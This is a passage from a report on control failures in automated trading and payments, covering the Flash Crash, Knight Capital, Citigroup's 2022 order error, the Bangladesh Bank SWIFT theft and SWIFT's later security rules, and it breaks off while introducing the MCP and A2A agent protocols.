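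According to a court order reported by Hedgeweek, the program modified its orders more than 81,000 times on 6 May, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders made up between 20 and 29 per cent of all sell orders. The program cancelled them at 2:40 New York time, about a minute before the steepest fall began. According to CFTC's *Release Number 7480-16* (2016), Sarao admitted to manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May.

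Aldrich and colleagues nevertheless think it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They used the complete list of E-mini orders, down to the millisecond, to test whether a surplus of sell orders far from the current price predicted a fall, and found little or no relationship. They think the fund manager's sale and the nervous market are enough to explain the crash, and their simulation of such a sale can produce a similar one.

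Their evidence has limits because nobody can rerun the day and outsiders can't see the code of the programs that were trading. Aldrich and colleagues accept that they can't rule out the possibility that some of those programs may have watched for distant sell orders and left the market because of them. The CFTC alleged only that Sarao contributed to the conditions that led to the crash, which is compatible with the large sale setting it off.

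The effect of the five-second pause is also disputed. The regulators credited it with giving buyers time to return, and CME's Duffy (2010) told the US Senate that the company's markets had functioned properly. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that public reports of trades in a large fund that follows the S&P 500 had been arriving increasingly late. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices recovered immediately after. Traders may have withdrawn because of the stale prices and returned once they could tell which prices were stale.

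Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and Berman's interviews count against it because most of the firms that normally stood ready to trade with buyers and sellers took their prices directly from the exchanges and did not depend on the delayed reports. The pause remains the more likely explanation, but one recovery is weak evidence of how well pauses work in general. FIA noted that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the number of orders near the current price stayed much lower than before.

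### Trading pauses and price limits

The United States already had circuit breakers that could halt the whole stock market, but the fall on 6 May was too small to trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of trading pauses for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every US exchange would stop trading it for five minutes. A shared rule avoided some of the confusion that arises when firms stop at different times.

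Over the first few months, the rule paused trading in about a dozen shares. Berman considered the trial a success but reported wide support for a gentler method, price bands. An exchange with price bands refuses trades outside a range around the recent price and lets other trades continue. This prevents a quote of one cent from leading to a sale at that price. US exchanges introduced such a system, called limit up-limit down, in 2013. If a share's price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

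Deciding how long a pause should last is harder. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee to the two regulators thought CME's five-second pause had worked well in May 2010 but might be too short after important news. Five seconds is enough time for a program to recalculate its prices but hardly enough for a person to find out what has happened. CME also has a safeguard that reacts to the speed of a price move. According to Topstep's *CME Velocity Logic*, a help page from a trading firm, this safeguard typically lasts 2 to 10 seconds, and CME cancels the aggressive orders that caused the event.

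Pauses and bands react to prices. An exchange can't tell from a price whether the seller made a mistake, and it may not notice a mistaken program that trades many shares without moving any of their prices very far. The firm that sends the orders has more information.

### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Knight Capital, a US broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 a software error cost it more than 460 million dollars. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how this happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

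The error occurred in SMARS, a program that received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to the exchanges to fill them. To buy 500 shares for a customer, it might send five orders for 100 shares each. An old SMARS feature called Power Peg counted the shares it had bought so that it would stop at 500.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to an earlier part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg. The move left Power Peg unable to stop, but nobody noticed because it was not in use.

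In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. The programmers planned to delete Power Peg at the same time, so that "yes" would switch on only the new service. A technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

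From then on, the same flag on an order called up the new service on seven servers and started Power Peg on the eighth. Checking the order's format could not have revealed this, because "yes" was a permitted value on all eight.

The first warnings came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when some customers' orders for pre-market trading caused an internal system to send emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

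When the market opened, the eighth server began to fill customers' orders and did not stop. Another part of Knight's software detected that the orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies.

Knight's technicians looked for the cause while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

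Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. US rules require brokers to mark such sales as short sales, but Knight's software marked them as ordinary sales, and the trades still went through.

In 37 of the shares, the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight's trades made up over half the volume. As a result, some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

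### The checks around the router

Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it, a simple check that could have limited the damage. If a customer wants 500 shares, the smaller orders that SMARS sends should not buy more than 500 in total. The check needs only a running total in separate software that can block the next order. It does not require judgement about whether the trade is wise.

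Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS, but the orders were correct at that point. It also limited how far an order's price could be from the market price. This limit did not cover orders that customers had placed in advance for the exchange's opening auction, including the 212 that triggered the failure. Even if it had, it would not have stopped a large number of orders at normal prices.

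The unwanted shares collected in an internal account with a limit of 2 million dollars. Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop an order, so the account went far beyond it while SMARS kept sending orders. Senior staff could see the positions growing on PMON, a monitoring system. PMON showed trades only after they had happened, did not display the limits and sent no automatic alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate.

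Knight's technicians also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. FIX sequence numbers did not protect against this kind of fault, because each unwanted order was a new message.

Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used test data for a weekend exercise and was still using it when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not ask whether other systems could send mistaken orders for other reasons.

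### The market access rule

US law already required brokers to guard against such errors. The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010, and brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011, more than a year before Knight's loss. The rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange, whether the orders come from its own traders, its customers or customers' programs trading under the broker's name.

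The broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
- block orders that are mistaken in price or size, or that appear to be duplicates;
- make sure that orders comply with other regulations.

The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

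Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they were sufficient. It mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned or point out that PMON could not block an order. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC ruled that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied.

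Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The SEC had not issued formal guidance on the rule, so other brokers studied the case to learn what the SEC expected of them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to clients, pointed out that the SEC had applied the rule to matters such as installing new code, leaving old code on servers and halting a system that behaves strangely.

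A good argument for wording as broad as "reasonably designed" is that a limit that suits a small broker would stop a large one from working. But the broad wording leaves each firm to find the gaps in its own controls. Knight's reviewers checked the firm's existing controls but didn't notice that one was missing.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell European shares worth 58 million dollars. The order-entry screen had one box for the value of the sale and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Each unit was worth more than 7,600 dollars, so the resulting basket of 349 sell orders totalled 444 billion dollars.

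Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority, investigated. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader did not notice the mistake at first. The trader checked a box that normally showed the value of the order, but a data feed had failed that morning, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other boxes on the screen showed the correct total.

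Traders could override soft blocks in Citigroup's system but not hard blocks. The order produced a single pop-up window with 711 warnings, including 65 from hard blocks, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). The window displayed 18 lines at a time and did not require the trader to scroll down. One soft block applied to baskets worth more than 100 million dollars, but because the data feed had failed, its warning showed only that the system could not find the basket's total value. The trader overrode all the soft warnings.

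A final window showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders went to CitiSmart, a system that divides large orders into small ones and spreads them over the day.

| Stage | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | None | None | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion | $196 billion |
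| CitiSmart refuses orders because of missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| CitiSmart suspends orders after selling begins | 242 | $163 billion | About $25 billion |

Citigroup had sold shares worth 1.4 billion dollars by the time the trader cancelled the basket. This was 0.3 per cent of the mistaken total but 24 times the intended sale. An index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost 48 million dollars.

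The trader had chosen to sell over the whole day, so CitiSmart released the orders in small pieces. This gave someone time to notice and probably prevented a much larger loss. At Knight, and in the E-mini in 2010, the programs sold as fast as their rules allowed.

### Missing limits and unread alerts

The hard blocks that worked stopped any single order worth more than 2 billion dollars or for more than 200 million shares. A basket of several hundred orders could far exceed these limits in total while each order stayed below them. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the firm had never added one in London. The FCA concluded that this one control would have prevented the incident.

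Another hard block compared an order's size with the number of shares normally traded in a day. It applied to orders sent directly to an exchange but not to those sent through CitiSmart.

A third control suspended trading in a share if its price moved beyond a set threshold after the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5 to 15 per cent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and had not reviewed it since. At 5 per cent, the control would have suspended more of the orders.

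Staff were also supposed to monitor such orders, but the team that normally did this was on leave, and another desk had taken over eight minutes before the trader placed the order. CitiSmart sent this desk 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but the desk did not raise the alarm. When its staff saw the market falling, they phoned other trading desks and checked the news to find out why, but did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders.

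A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed about the problem at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

The trader found the mistake while checking something else, when a risk screen at 9:07 showed a large and growing negative position instead of the expected positive one. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30.

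The FCA fined Citigroup about £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it about £33.9 million, roughly £62 million in total. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case, described it as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The PRA took the failings seriously partly because it had warned Citigroup about weak trading controls several times since 2018. It also criticised the firm for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. Citigroup had fixed most of the known weaknesses by then and planned to fix the rest before the end of 2025.

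Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup lowered the limit for a single order from 2 billion to 250 million dollars and returned the price threshold to 5 per cent. It also gave the London desk New York's basket limit of 4 billion dollars. This limit would have stopped a basket of 444 billion dollars, but it is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so a smaller error could pass unless another control caught it.

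### Kill switches

A kill switch stops a system's messages and cancels its open orders at once. Since January 2018, the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required investment firms that trade with algorithms to have one. A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at every exchange it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, since otherwise it could only stop everything. A companion regulation requires exchanges to have their own means of cancelling a member's orders, for example when the member can't cancel them itself.

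A kill switch would have helped Knight only if someone had been ready to use it. Knight's staff spent 45 minutes trying to repair a system they could have disconnected. At Citigroup, the people watching the market did not know that the orders they needed to cancel were their own.

Stopping can also leave a firm with half of a trade, if someone presses the switch after the firm has bought shares in one market but before it has sold matching ones in another. The switch can't cancel completed trades, so even if Knight had stopped after five minutes, it would still have had to sell what it had bought by then. An automatic limit that blocks the first excessive order avoids this problem.

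### Who answers for each check

The different checks belong to different parties, who have different information.

| Check | Who operates it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade controls on size, price and total exposure | The trading firm or its broker | They miss errors that stay within the limits or take a route they don't cover |
| Live monitoring | The firm's risk staff | Staff may miss the alert or not recognise the orders as their own |
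| Kill switch | The firm, with the exchange as a reserve | Someone has to decide to use it, and completed trades remain |
| Pauses and price bands | The exchange | They respond to prices and can't identify a mistake |
| Cancelling trades afterwards | The exchanges and, in the US, FINRA | Traders don't know in advance which trades will stand |

In the United States, the broker answers to the SEC for its pre-trade controls, even if a customer's program created the orders. This gives the broker a reason to check programs it did not write. The British rules also place the duty on the firm, which must have systems that prevent it from sending mistaken orders.

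These controls are difficult to evaluate because the public learns mainly about failures. A firm has little reason to announce that a limit blocked a typing error. The Citigroup notices are unusual because they give the value of the orders each control stopped. The hard blocks removed more than half of the basket without anyone having to make a decision, while the soft warnings and the monitoring teams stopped none of it.

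A tighter limit blocks more mistakes, but it also stops more legitimate orders. Citigroup loosened its price threshold in March 2020 because markets were volatile, and a limit of 5 per cent would probably have suspended many legitimate orders that month. The threshold stayed at 15 per cent for more than two years because nobody tightened it when markets calmed down.

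## The 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank and SWIFT's new rules for members

In February 2016, thieves used the computers of Bangladesh's central bank to order payments of nearly a billion dollars. Unlike the systems and staff that sent unintended orders at Knight Capital and Citigroup, the thieves had no authority to send anything. Swift's safeguards correctly showed that the messages came from Bangladesh Bank's systems, but this did not stop the thieves from taking 81 million dollars.

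*Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018) gives the most detailed account of the break-in. Nathan Shields, an FBI agent, wrote it to support charges against Park Jin Hyok, a programmer who allegedly worked for a North Korean government front company. Shields had to show only probable cause, and no trial has tested the evidence.

Bangladesh Bank is suing Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), a large Philippine bank, in New York over what happened to the money. Masley (2022), the judge in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, summarised Bangladesh Bank's complaint and had to assume at that stage that it was true. RCBC denies the allegations.

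### A year inside the bank

The intruders were researching banks in Bangladesh by October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they sent ten emails to 16 addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job applicant and linking to a supposed résumé. They sent more in February. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file.

By March the intruders had installed a program that let them come back whenever they liked. It disguised its communications as ordinary encrypted web traffic, which many monitoring systems ignore because they can't read it.

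Preparations in the Philippines began soon afterwards. On 15 May 2015 RCBC opened five accounts, each with a deposit of 500 US dollars, for customers who did not exist. According to the complaint, their driving licences were fake and their signatures did not match those on the licences. RCBC posted a thank-you letter to each customer, and four of the five came back as undeliverable. The bank's policy required it to follow this up, but nobody did. The accounts then sat unused for almost nine months.

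On 29 January 2016, exactly a year after the first emails, the intruders moved to the computer that ran Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT software. They tried to log in at least four times, once using the name of a South American currency exchange that had no account on the system. Shields thinks the intruders were breaking into both institutions at once and mixed them up.

The thieves had been in the bank's network for at least ten months by then. Swift could not see any of this, because it all happened on computers that the bank was responsible for.

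### Thirty-six payment instructions

Bangladesh Bank keeps its dollar reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On Thursday 4 February 2016, after Bangladesh Bank's staff had gone home for the Friday and Saturday weekend, the thieves logged in to the Swift software at about 8:36 p.m. Between about 8:55 and 10:30, when it was still Thursday morning in New York, they sent the New York Fed 36 instructions to pay money out of the account.

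The Fed paid one of the payment orders, for 20 million dollars, to an account in Sri Lanka. It rejected the other 35 because they did not name the US correspondent banks through which the money would leave the country. It then sent Bangladesh Bank Swift messages about the fault, as it would have done for any customer.

The thieves controlled the terminal that received those messages. They added the missing details to 34 of the instructions and resent them between 11:30 p.m. and 1 a.m. The Fed paid four of these, totaling $81,001,662.12, into accounts that RCBC held at three US banks. RCBC credited the money to four of the five fictitious customers. The most commonly cited figure for the whole attempt, $951 million, is consistent with the Sri Lankan payment plus the 34 corrected instructions.

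Bangladesh Bank's software normally left two local records of each SWIFT message, a printed or PDF copy and a database entry. The thieves' software interfered with both, and another program deleted the evidence. When staff came in on Friday, the printer wasn't working. One official later told the police that they had assumed it was an ordinary fault.

### What stopped the other payments

Pan Asia Banking Corporation, the bank in Sri Lanka, flagged the 20 million dollars and returned it. According to news reports from March 2016, the payee's name contained the misspelling "Fandation", and Deutsche Bank, an intermediary for the payment, had queried it.

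That left 30 corrected instructions, worth about 850 million dollars, which the Fed never paid. A Reuters investigation in July 2016 traced this largely to a coincidence. The fictitious customers' accounts were at RCBC's Jupiter branch, named after a street in Manila's business district, and "Jupiter" was also part of the name of a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. The Fed's sanctions screening flagged the word, and employees became suspicious when they looked at the instructions more closely.

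The shipping company had nothing to do with the theft. The alert was a false alarm like the one over Cuba Street, and structured addresses are meant to prevent both. This one saved more than 800 million dollars, but that is a poor reason to keep unstructured addresses, because four payments to accounts at the same branch still got through.

Chance therefore explains the trigger, but not everything that followed. Someone at the Fed still had to read the instructions and decide they looked wrong, and someone at Pan Asia had to question a payment that would have brought the bank a customer.

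The traffic itself contained more useful warning signs. According to Reuters, Bangladesh Bank normally sent the Fed fewer than two payment instructions a working day, and none in the preceding months had been for payments to private individuals. On 4 February the Fed received 36 in about an hour and a half, many of them for payments to individuals. Reuters also reported that the Fed had no system for detecting suspicious payments in real time. A rule that held any unusual burst of instructions until someone phoned Dhaka would probably have stopped the whole theft, including the 81 million.

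### Four days in Manila

The weekend in Bangladesh ran into the weekend in New York, and Monday 8 February was a holiday in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank's complaint gives this sequence of events at RCBC:

| Time in Manila | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 5 February | RCBC staff move 22.7 million dollars out of one of the fictitious customers' accounts |
| Friday evening | RCBC puts a hold on the accounts, and a senior manager has it lifted about 45 minutes later |
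| Sunday, 6:54 a.m. | Someone signs RCBC out of its Swift server |
| Monday | Bangladesh Bank sends three Swift messages asking RCBC to stop the payments and freeze the accounts |
| Tuesday, 9:11 a.m. | RCBC signs in again and receives the messages |
| Tuesday, by 11:37 a.m. | RCBC staff have moved out another 58.2 million dollars |
| Tuesday, 3:31 p.m. | RCBC puts a new hold on the accounts, which now contain $68,335.63 |

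If this is right, more than 70 per cent of the stolen money was still in the accounts when RCBC opened on Tuesday, and the hold placed on Friday evening would have saved it.

A remittance company changed most of the money into pesos, and much of it went to casinos. At one casino, 1.365 billion pesos (about 29 million dollars) was spent on gambling chips, which players could exchange for cash at the end of each night. Philippine law did not then require casinos to report suspicious transactions, so the money was hard to trace beyond the casinos.

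### How each safeguard performed

Shields describes the instructions as "real but fraudulent". Authentication correctly showed that each message came from Bangladesh Bank's own system and had not been altered on the way, so the Fed could not have detected the fraud by checking the signatures again. Swift's list of permitted correspondents did not stop the messages either, because Bangladesh Bank was allowed to send payment instructions to the Fed.

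The replies also worked, and they helped the thieves. When the Fed's system found missing details, it sent an error message explaining what was wrong, as a good payment system should. The protocol had no way to distinguish a thief from an honest clerk at the same terminal, so either would receive the same message. But the Fed could have treated 35 faulty instructions from a central bank as a reason to pause, because a sender that makes the same mistake 35 times in one evening either has a serious technical problem or is not the usual sender.

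Saltzer, Reed and Clark's end-to-end argument helps to explain why confirmation failed. A printed copy can reveal a false payment only if the thief can't control the copy. Bangladesh Bank's printouts and database entries both depended on the computer that the thieves had taken over, so two records gave little more protection than one. A list of the day's payments sent from New York to a different office in Dhaka, by a different route, would have been an independent check.

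The bank could have required a second employee to approve each payment, but this protects against an intruder only if the intruder can't also act as that employee. The thieves could impersonate staff who had permission to create and send messages. An intruder who controls both employees' computers can give both approvals.

Human review worked better than any other safeguard, but it was also the least consistent. Staff at Pan Asia sent back the only fraudulent payment they received. At the Fed, review began too late to stop four payments. At RCBC, someone noticed the suspicious transfers on the first day and froze the accounts, but a more senior person reversed the decision. Swift's rules could not make a receiving bank keep a hold in place.

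### Competing accounts of blame

Each institution has blamed a part of the system that another one ran. In the first weeks, Bangladeshi officials blamed the New York Fed for paying. The Fed replied that the instructions had been fully authenticated and that nobody had broken into its systems. In May 2016, Bangladeshi police accused Swift's technicians of weakening the bank's security while connecting it to a new domestic payment system. Swift rejected this and said the bank was responsible for its own computers.

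The Fed and Bangladesh Bank later worked together. The evidence in the New York lawsuit includes an affidavit in which the head of the Fed's financial investigations unit listed further US accounts held by RCBC.

Bangladesh Bank alleges that RCBC and several of its managers conspired with the thieves, arguing that only insiders could have supplied the details of accounts whose owners did not exist. In *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, the ruling that let the case proceed, Masley (2023) records that RCBC describes the opening of the accounts as "a lapse in protocols", denies any part in a conspiracy and says that the harm began with the break-in in Dhaka.

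Masley disagreed about where the theft began and traced it to the opening of the accounts. But Masley was ruling on whether a New York court could hear the case, and drew every reasonable inference in Bangladesh Bank's favour. The ruling does not settle whether RCBC's managers knew about the theft or were merely careless.

Bangladesh Bank's failings have received less public scrutiny. Mohammed Farashuddin, a former governor of the bank, led a government inquiry that reported in 2016. In December of that year he told Reuters that five officials had been negligent, but the government kept the full report private. RCBC is now trying to obtain the report.

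These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bangladesh Bank could have found the intruders at any time over ten months. The Fed could see that the instructions were unlike the bank's usual ones, and only RCBC was in a position to meet the accounts' supposed owners. Swift knew none of this, but only Swift could have set minimum security rules for all its members.

### The lawsuits and the police investigation

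Bangladesh Bank first sued in federal court in Manhattan in 2019. The judge dismissed the racketeering claim in 2020 and left the other claims to the state courts. According to InsiderPH's *RCBC appeal denied*, the bank filed a new complaint in New York's state court on 27 May that year.

Masley's April 2022 ruling dealt with casino defendants, although some newspapers reported it as a victory for RCBC. The court dismissed one casino operator, Bloomberry, from the case for lack of jurisdiction, and an appeal court upheld that decision, as GGRAsia reported. The ruling against RCBC followed in January 2023. RCBC appealed and denies the allegations, according to Reuters' *Philippine bank at center of cyber heist appeals New York court loss*.

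The appeal court let the case continue but narrowed it. According to The Daily Star's *NY court allows BB's lawsuit over reserve heist to proceed*, it threw out three claims based on conversion (wrongfully taking someone's property) and dismissed four current or former RCBC employees from the suit. InsiderPH reported that the court also refused to send the case to another jurisdiction.

By early 2026 the two sides had taken ten depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath, according to a 4 February ruling under the same case name (Masley, 2026). Lawyers had objected more than 500 times during one deposition and more than 400 times during another, and the court appointed a retired judge to supervise the rest. It also ordered Bangladesh Bank's governor, Ahsan Mansur, to answer questions about the bank's current review of the theft and the Farashuddin report. Mansur had left the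 post by April, when his deposition was due to take place, according to The Financial Express' *Ex-BB chief Mansur to testify in NY court on April 10* (2026).

The parties were supposed to certify the case as ready for trial by 17 April. On 21 April, Masley (2026) still listed the case as undecided in an order sealing some of RCBC's documents.

In separate proceedings, a Philippine court convicted RCBC's former branch manager of money laundering in January 2019. In September 2025, a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of 81 million dollars from RCBC, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). Bangladesh's police sent RCBC a copy of the order, but the order does not by itself move money out of the bank in Manila.

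The Bangladeshi police have also drafted about 10,000 pages of charges against 64 people and institutions. Naya Diganta's *আতিউরসহ অভিযুক্ত ৬৪ জন*, a Bangla newspaper report from June 2026, lists 36 of them in the Philippines and ten in Bangladesh, including a former governor of the central bank. The draft had gone to the attorney general's office for legal advice.

The first investigator on the case told Naya Diganta that the police had not found the scene intact. Bangladesh Bank had waited more than five weeks to file a case, and by then a foreign computer company and some local people had entered the scene without authorisation.

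On 25 November 2026 the police missed their report's deadline for the hundredth time, according to a Bangla article by bdnews24.com (2026). The magistrate set a new deadline of 30 December. Of the money that reached the Philippines, Bangladesh has recovered about 15 million dollars from a casino owner, and roughly 66 million is still missing.

### Punjab National Bank's missing entries

In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, one of India's largest state-owned banks, disclosed a fraud of about 1.8 billion dollars at a single branch in Mumbai. Indian investigators alleged that the bank's own employees, not outside intruders, had used its Swift terminal to help two jewellers' companies borrow abroad.

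The employees sent letters of undertaking, in which Punjab National Bank promised to repay a loan if another bank made one. The other banks, mostly foreign branches of Indian banks, received authentic Swift messages from a bank they knew, and lent the money. But the employees did not enter the promises in Punjab National Bank's main accounting system, and the Swift terminal had no automatic link to it, so the bank's books showed no debt. As each loan came due, a new letter could raise the money to repay it.

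According to investigators, this went on for years. It came to light in January 2018, after one of the officials involved retired. The companies asked for new letters, and the official's successors asked them for collateral. The companies said they had never needed any before, but the branch could find no record of the earlier letters.

The thieves in Dhaka tampered with records that the bank's software had made, while insiders in Mumbai left out records that a person was supposed to make. A bank can guard against both by having someone who can't send messages compare Swift's list of what the bank has sent with the bank's own accounts every day. Stronger logins would have done little in Mumbai, because the people logging in were the bank's own staff. India's central bank ordered banks to connect their Swift systems to their accounting systems by the end of April 2018.

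### Compulsory controls and yearly attestations

Swift announced its Customer Security Programme in May 2016, three months after the theft from Bangladesh Bank. The programme's central document lists security controls for the equipment and software that members use to connect to Swift. Swift's *Reinforcing the security of the global banking system* groups the controls under three aims: to secure the member's environment, to limit access to it, and to detect and respond to intrusions. Some controls are mandatory for every member, and the rest are advisory.

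The first version, published in 2017, had 16 mandatory and 11 advisory controls. The 2026 version has 26 and 6. Several of them match what went wrong at Bangladesh Bank:

- A member must keep its Swift computers separate from its general office network, so that a click on a false résumé does not lead to the payment terminal.
- Staff must log in with more than a password.
- The member must check that nobody has tampered with its Swift software or the database of messages.
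- It must restrict payments to what is normal for its business, for example by blocking instructions outside working hours.

The 2026 version also covers more of members' own systems. Many smaller institutions don't run a full Swift terminal. They use connecting software that passes instructions to Swift or to a company that handles the connection for them, and these members had less to comply with under the earlier rules. The new version extends the mandatory controls to the connecting software. It also makes protection compulsory for data moving between the Swift equipment and the internal systems where payments begin. Otherwise, an intruder could change a payment before it reaches the Swift terminal, without having to break into the terminal itself.

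Each year, between July and December, a member must submit an attestation, a formal statement of whether it meets each mandatory control. At first members could assess themselves, but since 2021 an independent assessor has had to check the statement. The assessor can be an outside firm or the member's own internal auditors, as long as they don't belong to the team that runs the controls.

Swift's main sanction is publicity among members. A bank can ask to see a correspondent's attestation and take a refusal as a warning. It can then limit the messages it accepts from that correspondent or withdraw its authorisation. Swift can also report members that don't comply to their supervisors. It has been reluctant to disconnect them, since that would cut off their customers too.

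Swift deliberately introduces new rules slowly. It announces changes in the middle of the year, and members attest to them in the second half of the following year. Each new mandatory control starts as an advisory one, which gives members at least two yearly cycles to plan and pay for it. This is reasonable for a small bank with a small budget, but a weakness Swift identifies today may stay open at some members for two years or more. Swift can issue an emergency release, but says it rarely does.

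### Screening, tracking and recall

Controls at the bank can fail, so Swift also added checks that don't depend on the bank's computers. Since the end of 2016 it has offered members a daily report, delivered through a separate channel, of the payments they have sent and received. To hide a theft, thieves would have to falsify this report as well as the bank's printouts, and they can't reach Swift's copy from the bank's network.

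In 2018 Swift began offering to screen members' outgoing payments. The member sets rules in advance, such as a maximum amount, permitted hours, or an alert for any payee it has not paid before. Swift's computers check each payment against the rules and can hold it until someone at the bank decides whether to release it. Because the screening runs on Swift's computers, an intruder can't switch it off by tampering with the bank's terminal. The rules resemble the pre-trade controls that brokers must apply to orders, but members choose whether to buy the service.

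A third measure helps banks stop payments they have already sent. Each payment now carries a unique reference that stays the same from the first bank to the last, so Swift can show the sender where the payment is. If the sender discovers a fraud, it can send a stop request quoting the reference. Swift can then alert the bank currently holding the payment, so the sender does not have to contact each bank in the chain.

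The four days in Manila showed that recall depends on speed. A recall request can stop money that is still moving between banks. Once the last bank has credited the account, the result depends on whether that bank acts quickly and whether local law allows it to take the money back. RCBC credited the fictitious customers on Friday, before anyone in Dhaka knew about the theft. Tracking would have shown Bangladesh Bank where the money was, but it would still have needed RCBC to keep the accounts frozen. This makes the daily report and the screening more important, because they shorten the time before someone notices a theft.

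### Evidence that losses have fallen

Swift reported in January 2018 that 89 per cent of its customers, who sent more than 99 per cent of messages on its main service, had submitted their first attestations. The figure counted every customer that had submitted an attestation, even if the attestation admitted to missing controls.

Figures on thefts are more informative, but Swift has published few of them. In a report on the three years after the Bangladesh Bank theft, Swift found that the typical fraudulent payment had fallen from more than 10 million dollars to between 250,000 and 2 million. Swift thought thieves had lowered the amounts to avoid detection. Less money is lost when a smaller payment gets through, so the drop is some evidence that the checks were working.

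In February 2018, thieves stole a far smaller sum from City Union Bank in India, using a method close to the one used against Bangladesh Bank. They sent three false instructions worth nearly 2 million dollars through the bank's Swift system and disabled the printer that should have produced the confirmations. Staff found the payments the next morning when they compared their accounts, and the bank blocked one of the three straight away.

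The figures and the case don't establish how much of the improvement is due to Swift's rules. The rules applied to every member at about the same time, so there is no comparison group. Banks had also read about the theft from Bangladesh Bank and had their own reasons to be more careful. The figures may miss some thefts, because Swift learns of them mainly from the victims, who may prefer to keep quiet. Swift also has a commercial interest in the figures, which support the value of some services it sells.

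Thieves may also have moved to other targets. In 2018, Shields already listed cryptocurrency exchanges among the same group's targets. In February 2025, thieves took about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit required several people to sign large transfers, but the thieves had altered the web page where the signers reviewed this one. The page showed a routine transfer while the signers approved a different transaction.

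## General agent protocols since 2024: MCP and A2A

Swift can require banks to follow its security rules because every bank on its network has agreed to its terms. AI agent protocols have no such membership and no shared network. Anyone can download a protocol's specification, write software that follows it and connect that software to the Internet.

MCP and A2A are two of the most popular of these protocols. MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A2A, which Google introduced in April 2025, lets an agent hand a task to another agent, often one run by a different organisation.

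### One purchase that needs both

Suppose the manufacturer tells its purchasing agent to get a price for 500 brackets if stocks are low. The stock figures are in the manufacturer's inventory system, and the supplier has a sales agent that prepares quotes.

The purchasing agent uses MCP to check stock. An MCP server, a program that gives agents access to the inventory system, sends a list of its tools with each one's name, required inputs and a description in ordinary language. The agent's model reads the descriptions, chooses a tool called `check_stock` and fills in the part number, BR7. The MCP client, which is part of the program that runs the agent, sends the request. The server looks up the part and returns the number in stock, say 120.

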